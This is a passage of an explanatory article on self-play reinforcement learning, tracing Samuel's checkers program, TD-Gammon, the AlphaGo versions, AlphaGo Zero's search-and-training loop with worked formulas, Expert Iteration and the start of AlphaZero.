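# Learning from the rules alone: self-play reinforcement learning, the game-playing breakthroughs, and what they say about the pace of AI

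## What does it mean for a program to learn from the rules alone?

Self-play reinforcement learning trains a computer program by having it play a game against copies of itself and adjust its play according to the results. It is a form of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs acquire skill from data or experience instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote out in full. The method goes back to the 1950s, but for most of its history it produced middling players, with one famous exception in backgammon. It became widely known in October 2017, when DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, published AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described this as learning *tabula rasa*, Latin for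 "blank slate".

### Reward, policy and value

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a learner that observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number indicating how good the action was. The learner aims to find the actions that bring the most reward. Supervised learning, which is more common, requires a teacher to supply the correct answer for every example. RL needs no teacher, but it faces a difficulty that Tesauro calls temporal credit assignment. In a board game the reward usually arrives only at the end, so a player who loses after forty moves does not know which move was the mistake.

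Most game-playing programs choose moves using a policy, a value, or both. A policy assigns a probability to each possible move. At noughts and crosses, a complete beginner's policy gives each of the nine empty squares a probability of one in nine. A value is the predicted final result from a given position. A program with accurate values could play well just by trying each legal move and picking the one that leads to the position with the best value.

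All but the smallest games have far too many positions to look up, so the program has to estimate. Programs now usually do this with a neural network, a mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear curve. The network takes the board as input and outputs an estimate. Training changes the weights in small steps to move the output closer to a target. Because similar boards produce similar outputs, the network can give a sensible estimate for a position that never came up in training.

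The games in this history are mostly two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Checkers, chess and Go are also games of perfect information, in which every player sees the whole state of the game. Backgammon is too, despite its dice, but poker is not, because players hide their cards. Silver and colleagues say their method applies most directly to zero-sum games of perfect information.

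### Why play against oneself?

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) uses noughts and crosses as an example in its first chapter, and the game is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose a program keeps a table with a value for every position, from 0 (Noughts wins) through 0.5 (a draw) to 1 (Crosses wins), and every unfinished position starts at 0.5. The program plays both sides, at first at random. After each game, it goes through the positions in the order of play and moves each value a tenth of the way towards the value of the next position.

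Suppose Crosses completes a row. The value of the position just before the winning move rises from 0.5 to 0.55, because the finished board counts as 1. When a later game reaches that position again, the value of the position before it rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over many games, the results affect the values of earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening. If the program also starts to favour moves that lead to better values, its play improves, and so do the games it learns from.

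Nobody had to collect games or label moves, because the computer can generate as many games as it has time for from the rules alone. Since the game is zero-sum, each result carries information for both sides. Self-play also provides an opponent of about the right strength, which improves by the same amount as the player. Against a perfect opponent, a random player never wins at noughts and crosses, so the results would do little to distinguish its better moves from its worse ones. Against a fixed weak opponent, it would soon win nearly always, and the results would no longer help it improve. When both sides play at random, the side that starts wins about 58 per cent of games, loses 29 per cent and draws the rest, so there are plenty of wins and losses to compare.

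To measure such improvement, researchers use the Elo rating, a scale of playing strength on which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50 per cent, a gap of 200 points gives about 76 per cent, and a gap of 400 gives about 91 per cent. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with *e* in place of 10, but a gap of 200 would then give only 62 per cent. They state 75, so they must have used base ten.) Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and they depend on who played whom. When Silver and colleagues rated their own programs, they included results of matches against human professionals, because games among the programs alone would have produced unrealistically high ratings.

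### Four things a designer can supply

How close a program comes to learning from the rules alone depends on what else its designer gives it. Any program that trains by self-play needs some source of information about which moves are legal, when the game ends and who has won. A designer may also supply records of human games. Hand-made features are quantities the program computes from the board because experts think they matter, such as the number of men guarding the back row in checkers, but they don't specify how much each quantity matters. Strategic advice tells the program what is good or bad, for instance that a king is worth more than an ordinary man, or that it should never consider a certain kind of move.

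Tabula rasa learning starts from random behaviour, with the rules of the task but no human games, hand-made features or strategic advice. People disagree about whether other choices, such as the shape of the neural network, should also count as human knowledge. Even if they don't count, very few programs before 2017 met the definition, and the people who built the early ones had good reasons not to try.

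### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote his first checkers program in 1952 and finished a version that learned in 1955, according to *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook. The program looked ahead, usually at least three single moves and never more than twenty, and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of terms that each measured a property of the board. It then used a procedure called minimax to work backwards through the tree of moves, assuming the opponent would always choose the move worst for the program.

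Learning meant finding good weights for the terms. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reports that his first attempts to have the program learn while playing both sides were "relatively unsuccessful". He therefore split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way of getting it unstuck. To adjust its weights, Alpha stored its score for a position and compared it, a move later, with the score that look-ahead now produced. If the later score was higher, the terms that had raised the earlier score deserved more weight. This is an early form of what researchers now call temporal-difference (TD) learning,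 in which each prediction moves towards the one that follows it.

Samuel supplied much of the program's checkers knowledge himself. He wrote the list of 38 terms, of which the program used 16 at a time. He fixed the most important term, the advantage in pieces, by hand, and valued a king at one and a half men. He notes that if he had reversed the sign of this term, the program would have learned to play better and better *give-away* checkers. He refused to add standard openings or other playing techniques. He also tried to do without the usual checkers concepts, but none of the several abstract scoring schemes he tested worked, and he couldn't find a satisfactory way for the program to invent its own terms.

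The program was much weaker than its reputation suggested. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes a less flattering account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the work on the later checkers program Chinook. Nealey had not yet won even the Connecticut championship. The position was a draw until he gave away a king on his sixteenth move, and the program then made a blunder that should have let him escape. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contestants for the world title and lost all eight. By then the press had convinced many people that computers had conquered checkers, and Schaeffer recalls a funding official who still believed this in 1992.

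Samuel moved away from self-play. He found that the program learned much faster when it studied book games, the published games of strong players. His 1967 follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, reports an improved version of this technique and a program that still could not outplay masters. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), a draft epilogue written after some 25 years on the problem, he regretted that he had never given the program the experts' own account of how they think.

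### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro's Neurogammon, a neural network that learned from recorded expert games and used hand-made features, won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. In the early 1990s, he built TD-Gammon to see how far a network could get by playing itself.

In the first experiments the network received only the raw board. *Applications and Case Studies* lists its 198 inputs, nearly all of which encode how many checkers of each colour stand on each of the 24 points, with separate inputs for one checker, two, three and more. The encoding took little knowledge of backgammon, though it took a fair amount of knowledge about neural networks. For every legal move the network estimated the value of the resulting position, and the program played the move with the best estimate, for both sides. After each move it changed the weights *w* by the rule

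w_(t+1) − w_t = α (Y_(t+1) − Y_t) · Σ_(k=1..t) λ^(t−k) ∇_w Y_k.

Y_t is the network's estimate at step *t*, so the first bracket is the change in the estimate from one position to the next. The gradient ∇_w Y_k gives the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate for position *k*. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly that change also corrects the estimates for earlier positions, and α sets the size of the step. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. The noughts-and-crosses table above follows the same rule, with λ at 0 and one independent weight for each position.

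With random weights, the network played its first games terribly, and they lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Within a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics such as hitting exposed checkers and playing safe. The best raw-board network had 40 internal units, and after 200,000 games (*Applications and Case Studies* gives 300,000) it played about as well as Neurogammon, which had expert games and expert features to work from. By the definition above, this was tabula rasa learning, 25 years before AlphaGo Zero.

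The TD-Gammon that became famous combined self-play with hand-made features, which Tesauro added from Neurogammon. Every version that challenged the world's best players had these features. Version 1.0 lost by 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.0, which also looked ahead to the opponent's reply, lost by 7 points over 38 games, and version 2.1, after 1.5 million training games, lost by a single point over 40 games to the former world champion Bill Robertie. These are short matches for a game with dice, so the opinions of experts who studied the moves are at least as informative as the scores. Robertie put version 2.1 within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Kit Woolsey, another top player, judged its positional sense "far better than mine" and found it weaker only in technical positions that a human could calculate. After TD-Gammon's analysis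 favoured an alternative, tournament players also gave up an opening move that had been standard for some thirty years.

Tesauro's explanation of why this worked is also the best guide to why it did not carry over to chess and Go. Much of the explanation concerns the dice, which force play into varied positions even if the program isn't designed to explore. In a game without chance, a program playing itself may see only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that seems to work as long as its opponent uses it too. Tesauro notes that researchers had seen such failures in both checkers and Go. Dice also help even random games end, which gives the program a result to learn from. Finally, dice ensure that a small change on the board produces only a small change in the chance of winning, which a network can approximate, whereas in chess a difference of one square can turn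 a win into a loss.

The other part concerns how a network learns. TD-Gammon's network first learned rules that count each feature of the board separately, such as "exposed checkers are bad", and only later learned rules that depend on context. In backgammon the simple rules were already enough to beat a typical beginner, which gave the later learning something to build on. Tesauro guessed that a program using such rules might play worse than a beginner in chess and Go, where a piece's worth depends heavily on the pieces around it. His network's estimates were also often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which would have been too much for master play if the errors had been independent. But the candidate moves led to similar positions with similar errors, which cancelled when the network compared the moves.

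He presented the point about chess and Go only as conjecture, and noise added on purpose can replace some of what dice provide. Still, results over the next two decades fit the conjecture. Blair (2018), in *Learning Games*, tells students that direct TD learning performs poorly in deterministic games such as chess, and that combining learning with tree search works better. Self-play did produce strong programs for chess, checkers, Othello, Scrabble and poker, but Silver and colleagues point out that all of them relied on hand-made features or templates for features, and that some also took piece values from their designers or trained against existing programs.

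### Go before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board wins. Two programs learned to play it by self-play with TD methods. NeuroGo, which Markus Enzenberger first described in 1996, used a neural network whose structure already reflected the Go concepts of connections between stones, territory, and "eyes" (enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive). It learned to predict territory. RLGO was simpler. It gave a weight to every possible pattern of stones on a 3 × 3 patch and added up the weights to predict the winner. Silver and colleagues rate both programs at a weak amateur level.

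Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) gave better results. It looks ahead by repeatedly exploring promising lines of play and favoring the moves that turn out well. To judge a position, MCTS programs of that period played it out to the end many times with a fast, simple policy. These simulated games are called rollouts. The programs used hand-made features in both the rollouts and the search, and they reached strong amateur level.

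AlphaGo combined this kind of search with deep neural networks, and its training started with human games. In the version that Silver and colleagues call AlphaGo Fan, a policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play RL. A separate value network learned to predict the winners of the policy network's games against itself. During a match, the policy network narrowed the search to likely moves, while the value network and rollouts together evaluated positions. Running on 176 graphics processors, AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015.

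AlphaGo Lee was similar but had larger networks and ran on 48 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Its value network learned from games that the full program, including search, had played against itself, and DeepMind repeated this cycle several times. Silver and colleagues call it a first step towards the tabula rasa method. In March 2016, AlphaGo Lee played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three one-minute periods. The match ended on 15 March, and the program won 4–1. The result surprised both researchers and the public because, as Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play*, computer Go had been stuck around strong amateur level for years.

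AlphaGo Master followed in January 2017 and won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same network design, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but it first trained on human games and kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made features and rollouts. In a later tournament at five seconds a move, DeepMind rated AlphaGo Fan at 3,144 Elo, AlphaGo Lee at 3,739 and AlphaGo Master at 4,858. By the formula above, the program that beat Lee Sedol should win fewer than two games in a thousand against Master.

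All of these programs had the rules. They differed in the other three supplies:

| Program | Human games | Hand-made features | Strategic advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program (1959, self-play) | None; book games in later versions | 38 terms, plus the piece count | More pieces are better; a king is worth 1.5 men |
| TD-Gammon, raw board | None | None | None |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 and later | None | Those of Neurogammon | A formula for doubling the stakes |
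| NeuroGo | None | Connections, territory, eyes | Do not fill your own eyes |
| RLGO | None | All 3 × 3 patterns | Do not fill your own eyes |
| AlphaGo Fan, Lee and Master | Yes | Yes | Do not fill your own eyes |

Silver and colleagues remark that all earlier Go programs used the advice not to fill in one's own eyes. The advice is sound because a player who fills in the eyes of a living group can lose the whole group, and a program that plays at random will do this constantly until it learns better.

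## How did AlphaGo Zero teach itself Go?

AlphaGo Zero had none of the human games, hand-made features or strategic advice that earlier versions of AlphaGo relied on. It kept their two main components, a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search, and joined them in a loop. The network suggests moves and evaluates positions, the search uses these estimates to find better moves, and training then adjusts the network so that it suggests those moves straight away. Earlier versions also searched before every move. According to Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*, the novelty is that AlphaGo Zero learns from the outcome of each search.

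The search has to be selective because Go is so large. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it at about 10^170 legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves per turn. A program that looked four moves ahead along every line would have to examine almost four billion positions. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, each evaluating at most one new position.

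### One network with two outputs

The network takes a position *s* and returns a policy p and a value v. The policy gives a probability to each of the 361 points on the board and to passing. The value runs from −1, a certain loss for the player whose turn it is, to 1, a certain win. A value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60 per cent chance of winning. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used separate networks for the policy and the value.

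The network's input consists of 17 grids of 19 by 19 zeros and ones. Eight grids mark the current player's stones, now and in the seven preceding positions, and another eight mark the opponent's. The last grid shows which colour is to play. The network needs the history because the rules forbid certain repeated positions, and it needs the colour because White receives extra points for moving second.

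Most of the network consists of convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights to every 3 × 3 patch, so once the network learns a pattern in one corner, it can recognize it anywhere on the board. The layers come in pairs called residual blocks. Each block adds its input to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. DeepMind used 20 blocks in one training run and 40 in another, followed by a few separate layers for each output.

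### How the search chooses a move

The search builds a tree of positions that starts from the current one. For every move *a* in the tree, the program stores the network's probability P(a), known as the prior, the number of visits n(a), and the mean value Q(a) of the positions it has evaluated beyond that move. A simulation is one trip down the tree and back. At each position on the way down, the program picks the move with the highest score:

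score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

N is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position, and the constant c sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high prior but few visits. It shrinks when the program visits the move and grows slowly when the program visits other moves from the same position, so the program eventually tries moves it has neglected.

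Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has made nine visits so far, with c = 1:

| Move | Prior P | Visits n | Mean value Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.6 × 3/7 = 0.357 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.3 × 3/3 = 0.600 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 + 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.050 |

The program tries B next, even though A's prior is twice as high. It then repeats the calculation for the opponent's replies to B, and so on, until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates this position once. Its policy output supplies the priors for the moves from there, and its value output replaces the rollouts used in earlier programs.

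The program then goes back up the path, adding one visit to each move and updating the mean values. Because Go is zero-sum, the value changes sign at every level. If the new position is worth −0.30 to the player choosing between A, B and C, B's mean value falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and its score falls to 0.337. A's score rises slightly to 0.371 because N is now ten, so the next simulation tries A.

When the simulations are finished, the program turns the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π:

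π(a) = n(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b n(b)^(1/τ).

The number τ is called the temperature. At τ = 1, the probabilities are proportional to the visits. If 1,600 simulations end with 500 visits to move A, 1,050 to B and 50 to C, π is about 0.31, 0.66 and 0.03. The program picks its move at random according to these probabilities, keeps the part of the tree below that move, and discards the rest.

AlphaGo Zero uses visit counts rather than mean values because a mean over two or three visits is unreliable, whereas a move can collect hundreds of visits only if its score stays competitive. A small advantage in mean value is enough to give a move many more visits. According to *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026), the visit counts approach a policy that essentially makes the scores of all moves equal. With the final counts above, the exploration term is 0.048 for A and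 0.011 for B. If their scores are equal, B's mean value is less than 0.04 above A's, yet B gets twice as many visits.

### What the network learns from

The program plays both sides of each game in this way until both pass, one side resigns, or the game reaches 722 moves. It then scores the board by the rules and gives every position in the game a target z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Each position yields a training example (s, π, z). To save time, the program resigns games that look clearly lost. It plays a tenth of games to the end regardless, and uses them to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5 per cent of the games it resigns were still winnable.

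Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises a wrong prediction of the winner. The second, called the cross-entropy, penalises the network for giving low probability to moves that the search favoured. The third discourages large weights, which helps to prevent the network from memorising its examples. (The c here is a different constant from the one in the search, and DeepMind set it at 0.0001.)

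In the example, suppose the network had predicted v = 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, so z = 1. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. With natural logarithms, the second is

−(0.3125 log 0.6 + 0.65625 log 0.3 + 0.03125 log 0.1) ≈ 1.02,

so the loss before the penalty on weights is about 1.66. The cross-entropy can't fall to zero here. Even if p matched π exactly it would be 0.75, because π itself spreads its probability over several moves. The gap between π and p determines the direction of the correction: training raises the network's output for B and lowers it for A and, slightly, for C. It also raises v. Each training step makes a small correction of this kind for 2,048 positions at once, which the system draws at random from the latest 500,000 games.

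### Why the loop improves play

AlphaGo Zero's training is based on policy iteration, a much older method for which Silver and colleagues cite a book from 1960. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating the current policy and replacing it with a better one. If the value of every position is known exactly, each round produces a policy at least as good as the last. AlphaGo Zero approximates both steps. Silver and colleagues call its search a policy improvement operator, a procedure that takes in a policy (here p) and returns a better one (π).

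The reason π should be better is not obvious from the score formula, which DeepMind's researchers designed by hand. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), by researchers at DeepMind and Columbia University, supplies an explanation. It shows that the visit counts approximate the solution to a simple problem: among all possible policies y, find the one that maximises

Σ_a Q(a) y(a) − λ · KL(p, y), where λ = c√N / (k + N).

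The sum is the average value of moves chosen according to y. KL(p, y) measures how far y departs from the network's policy p and is zero only when y equals p. Since p is one of the candidates and its penalty is zero, the highest-scoring policy must have an average value at least as high as p's. The number of legal moves is k. The weight λ falls as the search continues. With three legal moves and c = 1, it is 0.25 after nine visits and 0.025 after 1,600, so a long search relies more on the move values it has found and less on p.

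This argument holds only if the Q values are accurate, and they are not when training starts. With random weights, both outputs of the network are close to noise, and searching in the opening achieves very little. But late in the game, some simulations reach finished positions, which the program scores by the rules. The results of complete games also give the network some information about the positions that led to them. As in the noughts-and-crosses example, reliable values can then spread from the end of the game towards the beginning.

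The search also needs enough simulations. With k legal moves and N simulations, the gap between the visit counts and the exact solution would be at most (k − 1)/(k + N) for any move if the Q values stayed fixed. That is about 0.001 for three moves and 1,600 simulations, but 0.18 for the 362 legal moves on an empty Go board. With only 16 simulations on the empty board, the bound is 0.96, which guarantees almost nothing. If the program ran only one simulation, on the move with the highest prior, π would give that move a probability of one even if the simulation showed that it was terrible. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* confirms that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which uses the same kind of search, can fail to improve its network when the search doesn't visit all the available moves.

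*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* therefore replaces the visit counts with the exact solution. In tests on Atari video games and simulated control tasks, the modified program outperformed the original, especially with few simulations. Researchers are still working on this part of the algorithm, and *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) compares several newer methods with AlphaZero's original search.

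The other half of policy iteration is evaluating the policy, which self-play does through the game result, z. The search chooses the moves for both sides, so z is the result of search-guided play from each position, which is usually much stronger than the network's play without search. The squared error is smallest when v equals the average result, so training moves v towards the value of the improved policy. The next searches then use the new v to evaluate positions.

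However, z carries little information. A game of 200 moves gives the policy 200 search results to learn from but has only one winner. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) explains that shorter searches would produce more games, and so more winners to learn from, but their results would seldom differ from the network's priors, so the policy would hardly improve. Wu's open-source Go program KataGo, which follows the same basic scheme, therefore searches thoroughly on only a quarter of its turns and learns from those positions. It searches quickly on the rest so that it can finish more games. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) added the same technique to a different variant of AlphaZero and found that the variant learned more from the same amount of data.

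### Noise, temperature and the replacement test

Go has no dice to force varied positions, as backgammon does, so AlphaGo Zero adds randomness of its own. At the root of each search in self-play, it replaces the network's probabilities with

P(a) = 0.75 p(a) + 0.25 η(a).

The noise η is a random set of probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.03, which gives most of the probability to a few moves and almost none to the others. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.001 and the noise gives it 0.2, its prior rises to about 0.05. The search will then probably explore a move it would otherwise have skipped. If the move is bad, its Q stays low and it receives few further visits.

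However, Wu notes that most of the moves the noise promotes are bad, and that the network learns to predict some of them because the visit counts become its training target. KataGo subtracts the extra visits from the target unless the move turns out to be good.

The temperature adds variety too. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, τ is 1, so the program sometimes plays its second or third choice. After that, τ is close to zero, and the program always plays the move with the most visits. An intermediate value of τ = 0.5 would turn the counts of 500, 1,050 and 50 into probabilities of about 0.18, 0.81 and 0.002. Taken literally, the formula would also make the training target a single move from move 31 onwards, but Wu describes AlphaZero and its replications as training on the whole distribution of visits.

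A round of training can make the network worse, even with a better search. After every 1,000 training steps, the system therefore played 400 games between the new network and the best one so far, both using search and always choosing the most-visited move. The new network took over the self-play games only if it won more than 55 per cent. If the two were equally strong, the new network would pass by luck about 2 per cent of the time. A 55 per cent winning rate corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, so the test rejected many small improvements to avoid most false ones. KataGo uses a looser test, requiring 100 wins in 200 games.

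### The two training runs

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, both times from random weights and without human intervention:

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Residual blocks | 20 | 40 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Match result | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

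In the shorter run, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee's rating after 36 hours, while AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. Silver and colleagues report that it improved smoothly, without the oscillations and sudden forgetting that earlier research on self-play had led them to expect. After 72 hours of training, they played it against AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. If the games were independent, that score implies with 95 per cent confidence that its true winning rate was at least 97 per cent, equivalent to a lead of at least 600 Elo points.

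The three-day run used far more computing than its length suggests. Silver and colleagues list 64 graphics processors and 19 other servers used to adjust the network, but they don't give the number of machines that played the games. At 0.4 seconds per move and, say, 200 moves per game, a single machine would need over 12 years to play 4.9 million games. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have used something like 1,500 machines at once.

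In a tournament at five seconds a move, AlphaGo Zero, using the network from the longer run, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master. With a gap of 327 points, AlphaGo Zero would be expected to win 87 per cent of its games against Master, which is close to the 89 out of 100 it won in their separate match.

DeepMind also rated the network without search, having it always play the move it gave the highest probability. It reached 3,055, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which did look ahead, so the network had learned much of what the searches had found. But adding search still raised its rating by 2,130 points, so even after 40 days the search was far stronger than the network that learned from it. Part of this gap comes from the longer search, since five seconds allow roughly 20,000 simulations, more than twelve times as many as in self-play. Later networks played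 better without search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) rates KataGo's policy network alone as competitive with top professionals, after more than 15,000 GPU-days of training.

These match results and ratings all come from DeepMind, which released neither the code nor the trained network, but other groups rebuilt the method from the published description. Facebook's ELF OpenGo beat top human players 20–0, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), and the Chinese company Tencent produced another strong program, PhoenixGo. Leela Zero's network weights came from a community effort, according to Plaat. ELF OpenGo needed about 74 GPU-years of computing. KataGo, which also started from random play, surpassed it with about 1.4, thanks to improvements such as those above and some features specific to Go. The replications leave little doubt that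 the method works, though they don't verify AlphaGo Zero's exact rating.

### Would human games have helped?

To compare self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a second 20-block network for three days on amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. It had the same structure as the self-play network and almost the same loss, but the target π was the move the human player made, with a probability of one. The team also reduced the weight of the term for predicting the winner to a hundredth, because earlier networks had tended to memorise the results of human games.

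The human-trained network was stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting human moves. On a set of professional games, it predicted the move played in 54.3 per cent of positions, compared with 49.0 per cent for the self-play network after three days and 51.3 per cent for the larger self-play network from the 40-day run. But when each network guided a search, the self-play player overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours and ended up much stronger. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

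The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of professional games. The main text gives the advantage to the human-trained network, but the detailed results show the opposite, with an error of 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.177 for the self-play one. A network that rated every game as even would have an error of 0.25. If the detailed figures are right, the self-play network was better at predicting winners, even though it was worse at predicting professionals' moves.

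The experiment shows that self-play beats pure imitation of amateurs. It doesn't show that human games are harmful, because no program in the comparison started with human games and then continued with self-play. AlphaGo Master did, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero. But it also used the old hand-made features and rollouts, and either could have held it back. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's power to its freedom from "the limits of human knowledge". They may be right, but the published experiments can't separate the effect of the human games from that of the other differences.

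### How much did the network design contribute?

AlphaGo Zero differed from AlphaGo Lee in both its network and its training. To measure the effect of the network, Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same two million self-play games from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. Two were residual and two used an older 12-layer convolutional design. One of each type had separate policy and value networks, and the other combined them in a single network. All four then played using AlphaGo Zero's search.

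Changing to residual blocks raised the rating by over 600 Elo points. Combining policy and value in one network added about another 600, even though it made move prediction slightly less accurate. A combined network needs less computation, but Silver and colleagues think the main benefit is that it uses one representation of the board for both tasks, which makes it less likely to memorise details that help with only one.

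Together these gains are nearly as large as the 1,446-point difference between AlphaGo Lee and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero. Subtracting one from the other would be a mistake, because all four networks learned from games that AlphaGo Zero had already played, and AlphaGo Lee had no such data. Still, the comparison fits poorly with the announcement, in which Silver and Hassabis credit the change of algorithm with making the system much more powerful and efficient. A good part of the improvement seems to have come from better neural networks, which would also have helped a program that learned from people. AlphaGo Master supports this, since it was already 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee with the new network design, the new algorithm and a start from human games.

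### Expert Iteration

Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber at University College London independently developed much the same algorithm. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), they call it Expert Iteration and compare it to the way people learn a game, with slow analysis improving fast intuition. The expert is a tree search, and the apprentice is a neural network that learns to imitate it. The improved apprentice then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger. They published a version with only a policy network after DeepMind had submitted its paper but before that paper appeared. They had also developed their value networks by then, but published them later.

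Both groups had predecessors. In 2014, Guo and colleagues trained a network to imitate a tree search on Atari games, but the search never used the network, so neither could keep improving the other. A method from 2003 did repeat the cycle of search and training. It used a simple search that tried each move in many rollouts, then trained the policy to pick the best one. Silver and colleagues regard it as a forerunner of their policy training.

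Anthony and colleagues tested their method on a small 9 × 9 board of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones. Their experiments isolate some steps that DeepMind's paper doesn't test separately, including the choice of training target. They trained one network to predict only the move that the search chose, and another to match the whole distribution of the search's visits, as AlphaGo Zero does. The two were about equally good at predicting the chosen move, with errors of 47.0 and 47.7 per cent, but the network trained on the distribution was 50 Elo points stronger, give or take 13. The distribution shows when two moves are almost equally good, so the network can be less accurate in choosing between them and more accurate on decisions that matter more.

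In another experiment, a search with the policy network won 97 per cent of its games against the same search without it. The network made the search twice as slow, but doubling the number of simulations in the plain search raised its winning rate only to 56 per cent. Later apprentices playing without any search beat experts from earlier in training. Expert Iteration also learned faster than the policy-gradient method, which had refined AlphaGo Fan's policy network by making moves more or less likely according to the results of whole games. Anthony and colleagues add that their method was more stable, because a search considers several replies to each move and so is less likely to fit its play to one opponent.

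The finished program beat MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. It won 75.3 per cent of games when each side ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59.3 per cent when MoHex ran ten times as many. A newer version of MoHex, about 250 Elo points stronger on a larger board, was not publicly available for testing.

Anthony and colleagues' method differed from AlphaGo Zero in several details. They started from an ordinary tree search with random rollouts, which saved computation early on, and they kept using rollouts alongside the value network. They trained the value network on games that the apprentice played alone, because games between experts would have taken too long. They added no noise at the root, and they left out the replacement test because it would have taken too much computation, then found they didn't need it. They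 estimated that AlphaGo Zero's training used about 100,000 times as much computation as theirs.

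## Does the same method work for other games, and without being told the rules?

Go suits AlphaGo Zero's neural network unusually well because the rules are the same everywhere on the board, a stone's survival depends on the points around it, and a game can end only in a win or a loss. In chess, by contrast, a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting row, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and strong players often draw. AlphaGo Zero's success therefore left open whether the method was general or worked because of these features of Go. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces change sides and can return to the board.

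### What AlphaZero changed

AlphaZero kept AlphaGo Zero's loop of search and training, including the loss function, and removed the parts that depended on Go. AlphaGo Zero's value corresponded to a probability of winning. To allow for draws, AlphaZero instead predicts the expected outcome, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If a chess position leads to a win 30 per cent of the time, a draw 60 per cent and a loss 10 per cent, its value is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A position with a 20 per cent chance of a win and an 80 per cent chance of a draw has the same value, so the program rates the two equally.

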